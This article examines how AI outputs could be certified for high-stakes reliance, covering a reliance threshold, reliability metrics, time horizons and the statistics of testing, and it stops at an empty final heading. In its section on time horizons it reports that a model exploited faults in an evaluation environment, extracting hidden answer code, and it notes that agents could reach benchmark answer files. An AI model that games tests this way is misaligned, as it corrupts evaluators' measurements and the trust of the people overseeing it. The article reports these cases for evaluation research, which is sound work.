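# Certifying AI Outputs for High-Stakes Reliance: Tests of Reliability and of How the Answer Was Elicited

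## What it means to certify an output for reliance

Certifying an AI output means vouching for it before somebody acts on it. People and institutions now take advice from AI systems on illness, law and engineering, often without enough time to check it. Researchers have developed tests of how often these systems are right, how consistent their answers are, and how much an answer depends on the way somebody asked for it. Courts, regulators and auditors have begun to consider what such tests could support. Most of the difficulty concerns language models, the programs that run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive.

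Suppose a nurse on a hospital's night telephone line takes a call from someone with diabetes who is vomiting and breathing fast. An AI system processes the caller's description and recommends an appointment within two days. If that is right, the caller can sleep at home and a bed stays free, but waiting could be fatal if the caller has diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. A blood test would settle the question, but to get one the caller would have to make the trip that the system advised against.

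The example is realistic. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases from 21 fields of medicine, each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. In 52% of the true emergencies, the tool's advice was not urgent enough. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours, but it triaged strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly.

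An *output* is a single answer, recommendation, measurement or action that an AI system produces on one occasion. *Reliance* is acting on an output without first independently confirming that it is right. A nurse who tells a caller to wait because the system recommended it is relying on the output. If the nurse instead puts the caller through to a doctor and follows the doctor's own assessment, the nurse is not relying on the output, even if the doctor agrees with it.

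*Ground truth* is an independent answer against which someone can mark an output right or wrong. In the triage study, three physicians supplied it by assigning each case its proper level of urgency, using the guidelines of 56 medical societies, according to Fox News' *ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests*. Even this ground truth was a professional judgement, because the cases were written vignettes and no patient's later course could confirm the grading. Unlike testers, the nurse and others who rely on a system do not already know the right answer.

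A tester's results apply to the nurse only if their situations are alike, so any judgement needs a *context of use*, meaning the stated task, users, inputs and conditions for which someone judges a system or an output. *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), similarly defines a reliable system as one whose outputs consistently meet "a specific, well-defined set of requirements" in both new and familiar settings. "Medical triage" would be too broad a context for ChatGPT Health, because it performed so differently on strokes and on ketoacidosis.

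A *certificate* is a statement by a named party that a system or output met a stated standard, on stated evidence, for a stated context of use. A developer that says only that its chatbot is good at health questions has not issued a certificate, because it has given no standard, evidence or context of use. Developers can certify their own products, though readers can give those certificates less weight than independent ones. In early 2026, there was little besides developers' own statements to support reliance on consumer health chatbots. Ramaswamy told Fox News that no independent body evaluates them before release.

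### How sure is sure enough

How high the standard should be depends on the stakes, and simple arithmetic gives the relation. Let *p* be the probability that the output is right. Acting on a right output gains an amount *B*, and acting on a wrong one loses an amount *L*, both measured against what the person would have done without the output. On average, relying yields

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Relying beats ignoring the output when this sum is above zero, that is, when *pB* > *L* − *pL*. Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*L* + *B*) > *L*, and so

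*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct output does good, relying on the output is worthwhile when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm, that threshold rises to 99%, and at 999 times it rises to 99.9%.

The value of *p* has to come from outside the formula, and tests seldom report the figure the nurse needs. Triage studies report what share of emergencies a system misses. A nurse who sees advice to wait needs to know what share of such advice is wrong, and that depends on who calls. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* graded three newer chatbots on respiratory questions against reference answers fixed in advance. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

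If 50 of 1,000 callers have a true emergency and, generously, each system correctly tells the other 950 to wait, then at ChatGPT-5.5's error rate 954 callers are told to wait. That advice is right for 950 of them, so *p* is 99.6%. At Gemini's error rate *p* is 99.2%, so both systems clear a threshold of 99%. At Grok's it is 98.9%, just short. Even a tool that missed 52% of emergencies, as ChatGPT Health did in its own test, would be right 97.3% of the time when it advised waiting, though that is below the threshold.

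Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 callers have an emergency. ChatGPT-5.5's rate then gives 99.1% and Gemini's 98.3%, so Gemini no longer qualifies, although the system hasn't changed. (Fifty answers are too few to settle differences this small.) The nurse therefore needs a certificate that states the context of use, as well as *L* and *B*, which depend on the person relying on the answer. A caller who lives across the road from the hospital has less to gain from staying at home than one who lives three hours away, and should ask for more certainty before doing so.

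A person can check an output instead of relying on it. If a perfect check costs *C*, a person who checks and acts only on right outputs gets *pB* − *C* on average. That is better than relying whenever *C* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, the expected loss from error. With *L* at 99 times *B* and *p* at exactly 99%, checking is better whenever *C* is below 0.99*B*, which is almost the whole of the possible gain. People should therefore check when *C* is small, and certificates are most useful when checking is impossible or *C* is very large.

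### Vouching for a system, an output or a proof

A certifier can vouch for a system as a whole or for a single output. Certifying a system relies on its test record and covers outputs nobody has seen yet, but it describes only average reliability. Certifying a single output, such as one recommendation to one caller, relies on whatever evidence bears on that case, and how to do this without an answer key is a separate problem. The distinction matters because averages can hide large differences between types of cases. ChatGPT Health's overall score on emergencies, for example, understated the reliability of its advice on strokes and greatly overstated the reliability of its advice on ketoacidosis.

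Certifiers can sometimes verify an output directly, without relying on the system's record. The clearest examples are in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

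If each family answers one problem, the model produced a result that OpenAI chose to publish for about one problem in eleven. No one would certify a system in general on such a record. OpenAI has not released the other problems, so outsiders can't tell whether the model stopped without a proof or wrote false ones. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to release them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But a theorem whose formal proof passes the checker would be just as true if the model had failed on every other problem.

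Errors soon surfaced in manuscripts without such proofs. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to the repository's own count, cited by Infobae, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain faults. A day after the release, it withdrew three papers, which the blogger thezvi says in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) came from a cluster with no Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI revised 14 more papers.

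Readers of the unformalised papers have to rely on expert scrutiny, which is slow. Melissa Lee of Monash University recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, which called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination", but that reply doesn't settle the matter because it also needs checking.

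A formal proof may certify less than people assume. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that a successful Lean check establishes the theorem only as it is stated in Lean. A reader still has to confirm that the Lean statement has the same meaning as the English one, and the check does not verify the accompanying written argument. In one of their examples, a user gave ChatGPT a "proof" that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The user's argument relied on the incorrect factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The user asked for a Lean version, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, so the check passed even though the user's argument was wrong.

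Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this sort in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper needs four additional derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean estimate needs five because the code follows a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the Lean statement is faithful, the code is enough for someone who wants only to use the theorem, but not for an engineer who wants to borrow an intermediate estimate from the paper.

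A proof also has to be available for outsiders to check. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page proof, so outsiders have to rely on the company's claim. A committee of five physicists has the proof and, Hindustan Times reports, wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

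Most advice comes with reasons but no proof. In one of the asthma cases that Fox News describes, ChatGPT Health noted early signs of respiratory failure but still recommended waiting. Reasons are worth reading, because an attentive reader could have caught that contradiction. But even a perfectly coherent explanation would not have shown that the patient was safe.

### Why the way of asking matters

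For a blood test, almost the only question is how often it is right, because the analyser gives much the same reading whoever loads the sample and whatever they hope to find. A language model's answer can differ between users who ask the same question, and it can also depend on what they hope to find. Answers to the same question differ because the model writes piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. If "urgent" and "routine" are almost equally likely at some early point, the choice between them can affect everything after it, so two nurses who type identical words may read different advice. Operators can reduce the randomness, which makes the answers steadier but no more correct. Measures of reliability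 deal with this first kind of variation.

The probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including phrasing and passing remarks that have little to do with the patient's condition. Ramaswamy and colleagues included versions of their cases in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a changed recommendation by a factor of 11.7, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, though its existence is much less so. A relative's opinion is only slight evidence about the patient's condition, because it isn't based on clinical measurements such as blood acidity.

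A second question for a language model is therefore whether it would have given the same answer if someone had asked differently. The *p* in the threshold depends on both the system and how someone asks, so a nurse who words the question differently from the testers may face a different *p* from the one they measured.

*Elicitation*, the usual term for the manner of asking, has two senses in AI testing. In the first, evaluators elicit a model's capabilities to find out whether it can do something, such as break into a computer network. They try many prompts, supply tools, allow repeated attempts and sometimes train the model further, because one failure after a half-hearted request proves little and they don't want to underestimate the model. In the second sense, which matters more for reliance, elicitation means everything about how someone obtained an output, including the wording, the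 order of the options, the earlier conversation, the instructions and the settings. The concern here is an elicitation artefact, a feature of the answer that comes from how the question was asked rather than from its subject.

A single prompt can both draw out a model's ability and bias its answer. Among the instructions that OpenAI gave its model for the 4,000 problems, thezvi quotes one about problems that mathematicians regard as open: "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution." This instruction makes sense as a way to draw out ability, since a model that assumes open problems are hopeless may not try. But it also tells the model what kind of answer the questioner wants, so the model may present a solution when it has none. This pressure does no harm when the result has a faithful Lean proof, because the checker's verdict doesn't depend on how the proof was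 produced. A nurse who types "this can wait until morning, can't it?" has no checker, and if the system agrees, that may be partly because of how the nurse phrased the question.

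## Measuring how reliable a system is

The simplest way to test a system is to ask it each question once and measure its accuracy, the share of answers that are right. *Reliability* is how dependably a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. A triage system that gets 90% of cases right might fail every time on diabetic ketoacidosis, or it might fail on any case one time in ten. A hospital could work around the first system's failures by sending every caller with diabetes straight to a doctor. That wouldn't work for the second system, because its failures are equally likely for every caller.

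In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures for comparing the reliability of AI agents, which are language models equipped with tools so that they can act, for instance by searching the web or changing a booking. They divide reliability into four parts, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. *Consistency* means giving the same result when the same task is run again. *Robustness* means performing as well when the same task comes with different wording, format or surroundings. *Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. *Safety*, in their narrow sense, is how rarely the agent breaks its rules and how little harm follows when it does.

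Engineers in those industries define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Aviation certifiers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues don't think anyone can yet compute such a figure for a general-purpose agent. People disagree about what counts as a failure, the range of tasks has no limit, and conditions drift as software and users change. A certificate for a narrow context of use would ease the second problem by fixing the range of tasks in advance.

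### Running the same task again

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records the share of runs that succeed, *p*. The variance of a success-or-failure result is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of ¼ when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum gives 4*p*(1 − *p*), a measure of inconsistency that runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting it from 1 gives

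1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)².

The agent's score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is how often the agent solves a given task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0.

Another measure, pass^*k*, is the chance that an agent solves the same task on all of *k* runs, averaged over tasks. The more common pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds. If runs are independent, a task with success rate *p* contributes *p*ᵏ to pass^*k* and 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ to pass@*k*.

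Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks, and each succeeds 90% of the time on average. One is steady and always solves the same nine tasks but never the tenth. The other is erratic and has a 90% chance of solving each task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Success on all five runs (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
| Success on at least one of five runs (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |

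Someone who can check answers quickly and perfectly, such as a mathematician with a Lean checker and a faithful statement of the theorem, is better off with the erratic agent, because they can run it until an answer passes. Someone who has to rely on a single unchecked answer to a randomly chosen task has no reason to prefer either agent, since *p* is 90% for both. The steady agent becomes better once a certifier learns where it fails, because the certificate can then exclude the tenth task from the context of use. This raises the steady agent's *p* to 100%, while the erratic agent's stays at 90% whichever tasks the certifier excludes.

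Inconsistency can also be wrong in itself. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three of five runs and refuses the same request in the other two. Two customers with the same claim could get different answers, which exposes the airline to complaints and perhaps to legal liability, even if the agent's overall accuracy is respectable.

With only a few runs, the score overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task will succeed in all five of five runs 59% of the time, and will then look perfectly consistent. On average, such an agent would score 0.71 over five runs instead of its true 0.64, and an agent with a 50% success rate would score 0.2 instead of 0. An earlier version of the formula understated consistency. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research group's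 own dashboard, that version gave a zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the published paper uses the corrected formula.

Three more measures concern how the agent gets to its result. One compares the types of action it takes on different runs, another compares the order of those actions, and the third tracks how much its use of time and money varies. These may matter a great deal to an auditor who has to reconstruct decisions, but probably not to a nurse who needs the right level of urgency. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may leave out measures that don't suit their purpose.

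### Changing the conditions and asking for confidence

For robustness, the tester compares accuracy under altered conditions with accuracy under the original ones. Prompt robustness, which concerns the wording of the instructions, is

*R* = accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on the original wording,

with a ceiling of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 68% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.85. The same ratio serves for faults in the agent's tools and for changes in its surroundings, such as a database that starts to write dates differently. Because the ratio compares averages, it can hide changes in individual answers. If a paraphrase spoils ten tasks and rescues ten others, the score is still 1, although twenty users would have got a different result by asking differently.

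Predictability depends on the agent's own estimate of its success. *Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right. To measure it, the tester groups answers by confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an agent claims 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 45 right, then claims 60% confidence on 40 tasks and gets 24 right. The gap is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the error from 1, which gives a score of 0.91.

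*Discrimination* is the chance that an agent is more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Statisticians call this AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A value of 1 means the agent ranks every success above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

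The *Brier score* reflects both properties. For each task, the tester takes the difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), then squares it. The score here is 1 minus the average of these squares. The agent that always claims 90% gets 0.91. An agent with the same accuracy that claims 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong gets 0.99. The gap is small, even though only the second agent's confidence helps sort right answers from wrong ones. A high Brier score can therefore come mostly from high accuracy.

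### Results for fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and its airline part has 50 tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes database records. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26, which is a small number for a comparison.

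Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers used the least random setting wherever a model offered one, so the results may overstate how consistent the models are at ordinary settings. They also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write five paraphrases of each task, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. One paraphrase was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" They renamed fields, reformatted data, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

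Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score but excludes safety, rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved clearly, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Compliance also improved, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules, although GPT-4o judged the violations. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Outcome consistency stayed low. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall on GAIA than their predecessors.

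Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more between runs. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Among the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent fails five tasks in six and still scores 0.69, so the score is not the probability that an answer is right. Its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of ten other agents, because it fails so regularly. The most accurate agent has a discrimination of only 0.54 and a Brier score of 0.81. Predicting an 80% chance of success for every task would have given a better Brier score, 0.84.

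Agents did better on robustness. Most scored close to 1 for faults and changed surroundings, while their scores for paraphrases ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents cope with technical failures but do worse when the wording changes. The way they injected the faults may partly explain this. In their published outline of the code, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment followed this outline, agents encountered a fault on about 2% of their calls rather than 20%, which is a much easier test.

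Scoring can also be unreliable. An audit of the GAIA set-up found that agents could access the answers in a file stored beside the task and on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both before producing the final results. On τ-bench, removing the 24 faulty tasks raised accuracy and especially improved calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

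### How a stricter standard shrinks the task

An institution that demands a higher success rate usually has to settle for easier tasks. Figures from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, show how steep this tradeoff can be. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon. For each model, METR fits one curve of success against task length and reads off the lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

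The curve is logistic, so the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the task length doubles. The odds are even at a 50% success rate, four to one at 80% and 99 to one at 99%. If doubling the length halves the odds, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 99% horizon of 73 seconds. If doubling the length cut the odds by only a third, the curve would be flatter and the same model's 80% horizon would be about 11 minutes.

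METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes on its original set of tasks. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who needs success every time could therefore rely on GPT-5 for only about a third of these tasks, and would have to know in advance which ones.

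The figures depend on the set of tasks. METR has since moved to a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reads a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5 from the chart for that set. The same chart gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Comparing a 50% horizon from one set with an 80% horizon from the other would be unfair, even for the same model.

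Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on a 50% success rate does not address reliable performance at all, and he is right that nobody would certify a triage system on that basis. Witkin grants in *Against the METR graph* that the 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate, though they are much shorter. METR expects the trend to hold at higher success rates too, but it doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The trend is therefore an extrapolation at the success rates that matter most in medicine or law.

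The measurements are also vulnerable to cheating. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's estimated horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating attempts.

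Even an honestly measured time horizon describes performance on tasks that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Both reports are reasons to test a system on the work that its certificate will cover.

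### Answering or deferring

A system doesn't have to be right every time if it can indicate when users shouldn't rely on it. Under the threshold from the previous section, users rely on an output when its probability of being right exceeds *L*/(*L* + *B*) and otherwise defer to a person. If an error does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 95%.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Relying on all of them yields 900*B* − 100 × 19*B*, a loss of 1,000*B*. Now suppose the system assigns 99% confidence to half of its answers and 81% to the other half, and both figures are accurate. A nurse who relies only on the first half, and sends the other 500 callers to a doctor, gets 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones from the system. This yields 495*B* − 5 × 19*B*, a gain of 400*B*.

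Both calibration and discrimination matter. If the system claimed 90% for every answer, its calibration would be perfect, but the nurse would have to defer all 1,000 cases. If it claimed 97% for the weaker half, it would still rank the two halves correctly, but the nurse would accept every answer and again lose 1,000*B*. A hospital could correct for this overconfidence by testing the system on cases with known answers and raising the threshold above 97%. Changing the threshold wouldn't help if the system claimed 90% for every answer, because the claims wouldn't distinguish one case from another. An average calibration error is also a poor guide to the threshold, because the nurse needs to know how accurate answers are when the system claims about 95% or more.

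This rule would not work well with current agents. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that all of them were severely overconfident, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models. When the researchers simulated abstaining on the least confident answers, most models did no better than if they had abstained at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did a little better. On GAIA, most models were at least modestly able to abstain on their worse answers.

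More elaborate methods have also had limited success. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 worked answers to questions in medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general knowledge from six models that write out their reasoning. They then compared more than ten methods of predicting from a worked answer whether its final answer was right, most of which trained a small separate program to do this. The best discrimination was 0.672, which means the method ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about two times in three. A different method had the best calibration error, 0.148, or nearly 15 points. The six models are openly available and fairly small, so a leading commercial model might do better or worse and would need to be tested separately.

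Users of commercial chatbots can usually see only the confidence that the chatbot states in words or numbers. The model also has an internal measure of confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 openly available models. Across individual questions in eight classification tasks, the average correlation was only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Results also varied by task and model in two further tasks with free-form answers, which needed a different internal measure.

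The internal probabilities can also be wrong, so a weak correlation doesn't by itself prove that the stated confidence is misleading. Comparing stated confidence with actual correctness gives better evidence. Models with extra training to follow instructions, the kind most people use, had an average calibration error of 0.287 in their stated confidence, against 0.191 for models without it. Zhang and colleagues also found that putting approving or critical remarks before a question could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal probabilities. They recommend checking stated confidence on separate examples before basing any decision on it, and a certifier would need to take those examples from the context in which the certificate will be used.

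### Whether better systems will make these measures redundant

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one on a fixed set of tasks that a user can avoid and the other unpredictably. This difference would disappear if both were always right, since a perfect system is also perfectly consistent and can safely claim complete confidence every time. Some people might therefore conclude that developers need only raise accuracy to make a system reliable. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that argument for a perfect system but reply that present agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

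The objection quickly gains force as accuracy rises. For an agent with average success *a*, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², the value it takes when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task. At 90% accuracy it can range from 0.64 to 1, and the erratic and steady agents above are the two extremes. At 99% it can range only from 0.96 to 1. The chance of five successes in a row is between 59% and 90% at 90% accuracy, and between 95% and 99% at 99% accuracy. Consistency becomes nearly redundant at high accuracy, though a user with a threshold of 99.9% would still want to know whether the 1% of attempts that fail are on cases that can be avoided.

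Accuracy puts no such limit on robustness. An agent could solve every task in a benchmark as written and still fail when a user misspells the request, because the score covers only the wording that the testers used. Accuracy doesn't guarantee compliance either. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly for the right customer but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. A test that looked only at the final state of the database would count this as a success, even though skipping the check could let someone who had guessed the reference change the booking.

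## How much testing a claimed error rate needs

A threshold of 99% is useful only if someone can show that a system meets it, and a short test can't do that. A system that gives wrong advice in 3% of cases still has a 22% chance of getting 50 test cases in a row right. Stricter claims need more test cases to support them.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Let *q* be the system's true error rate, which is 1 − *p* in the notation used so far. If the test cases are independent, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

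(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 50 clean cases, the tester can claim only that the error rate is below about 6%. By the exact formula, a claim of "under 1%" requires 299 clean cases, and "under 0.1%" requires 2,995. A person can tolerate an error rate of at most *B*/(*L* + *B*), so they need about 3(1 + *L*/*B*) clean cases. This number grows almost in proportion to the harm an error would do.

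These claims have 95% confidence, which means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The share of passing systems that meet the standard can still be well below 95%. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, 90 with an error rate of 1% and 10 with a rate of 0.1%. On average, 4.5 of the bad systems and 7.4 of the good ones will get through 299 cases without a mistake, so more than a third of the certified systems don't meet the standard.

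In the same example, about a quarter of good systems fail a test that permits no errors. Permitting one error raises the number of cases needed from 299 to 473, but fewer good systems fail.

| True error rate | Passes 299 cases with no failures | Passes 473 cases with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

The tester has to choose between these designs before testing begins. If the tester plans 299 cases, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, a system with a 1% error rate has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises to nearly 8%. Repeating the whole test is worse, because a developer who can try 14 times with fresh cases has a better than even chance of getting a system with that error rate through.

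Testers can save a lot of work by concentrating on the cases where errors matter. The nurse wants the system to be right 99% of the time when it advises a caller to wait. If 50 of every 1,000 callers have an emergency and the system is always right about the others, it can miss up to 19% of emergencies and still meet that threshold. A test of 15 emergencies without a miss would be enough to support the claim that it does. If 100 of every 1,000 callers have an emergency, the limit falls to 9% and the test needs 32 emergencies without a miss. In the respiratory study, ChatGPT-5.5 had 4 such misses in 50 answers. If those answers were independent, its true miss rate could be as high as 17%, which is acceptable on the telephone line with 50 emergencies per 1,000 callers but not on the one with 100.

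### Claims that testing can't reach

For the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours, the same formula requires about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Such a strict standard makes sense for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

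They also calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, *t* hours without a failure give even odds of another *t* hours without one. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure therefore require a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. This is a third of the earlier figure because even odds are a weaker requirement than 95% confidence.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, another 1993 paper, by Butler and Finelli, considered testing many copies at once. Their example was a system that may fail on no more than one 10-hour flight in a billion. They allowed a 5% risk of rejecting a good system and a 1% risk of accepting one ten times worse. Even with 10,000 copies running, they would expect the test to take 342 years.

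Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because the faults that cause failures most often are found first and the rest take increasingly long to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, that average had more than tripled, but total testing time had reached 70 times the new average. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so some of the earlier test evidence no longer applies.

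Aircraft do get certified, and they have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that certifiers don't rely on testing alone. Engineers analyse what could go wrong, write requirements that prevent it and check that the design and the code meet them. If this work makes a certifier 95% confident that the system contains no relevant faults, *n* hours of testing without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours, instead of *n*. A new aircraft also doesn't need evidence for its whole fleet's lifetime when it enters service. If the first year involves 100,000 hours of flying, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough, and a first year without failures then provides evidence for the next.

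The argument depends on the initial 95%, which is a judgement. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of confidence based on a developer's methods. In their simplest model, if a method has succeeded on all *n* previous products, its expected chance of succeeding on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 95% would take 18 successes in a row, and few methods have a documented record like that. Examining the design directly can give stronger grounds for confidence than a track record, but only if someone understands the design.

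Bloomfield and Rushby think this understanding is out of reach for most AI systems. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights by trial and error, and nobody can show by inspecting them that the system will always behave properly. They prefer to put a simpler component around the AI and certify that component instead. For example, an AI might fly an unmanned aircraft while a conventional navigation system checks that the aircraft stays within permitted airspace and takes over if it doesn't. Similarly, a hospital could send every caller with diabetes who is vomiting to a doctor, whatever the AI recommends. Such a rule covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, and it still needs a correct description of the caller's symptoms.

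### Claims that testing can reach

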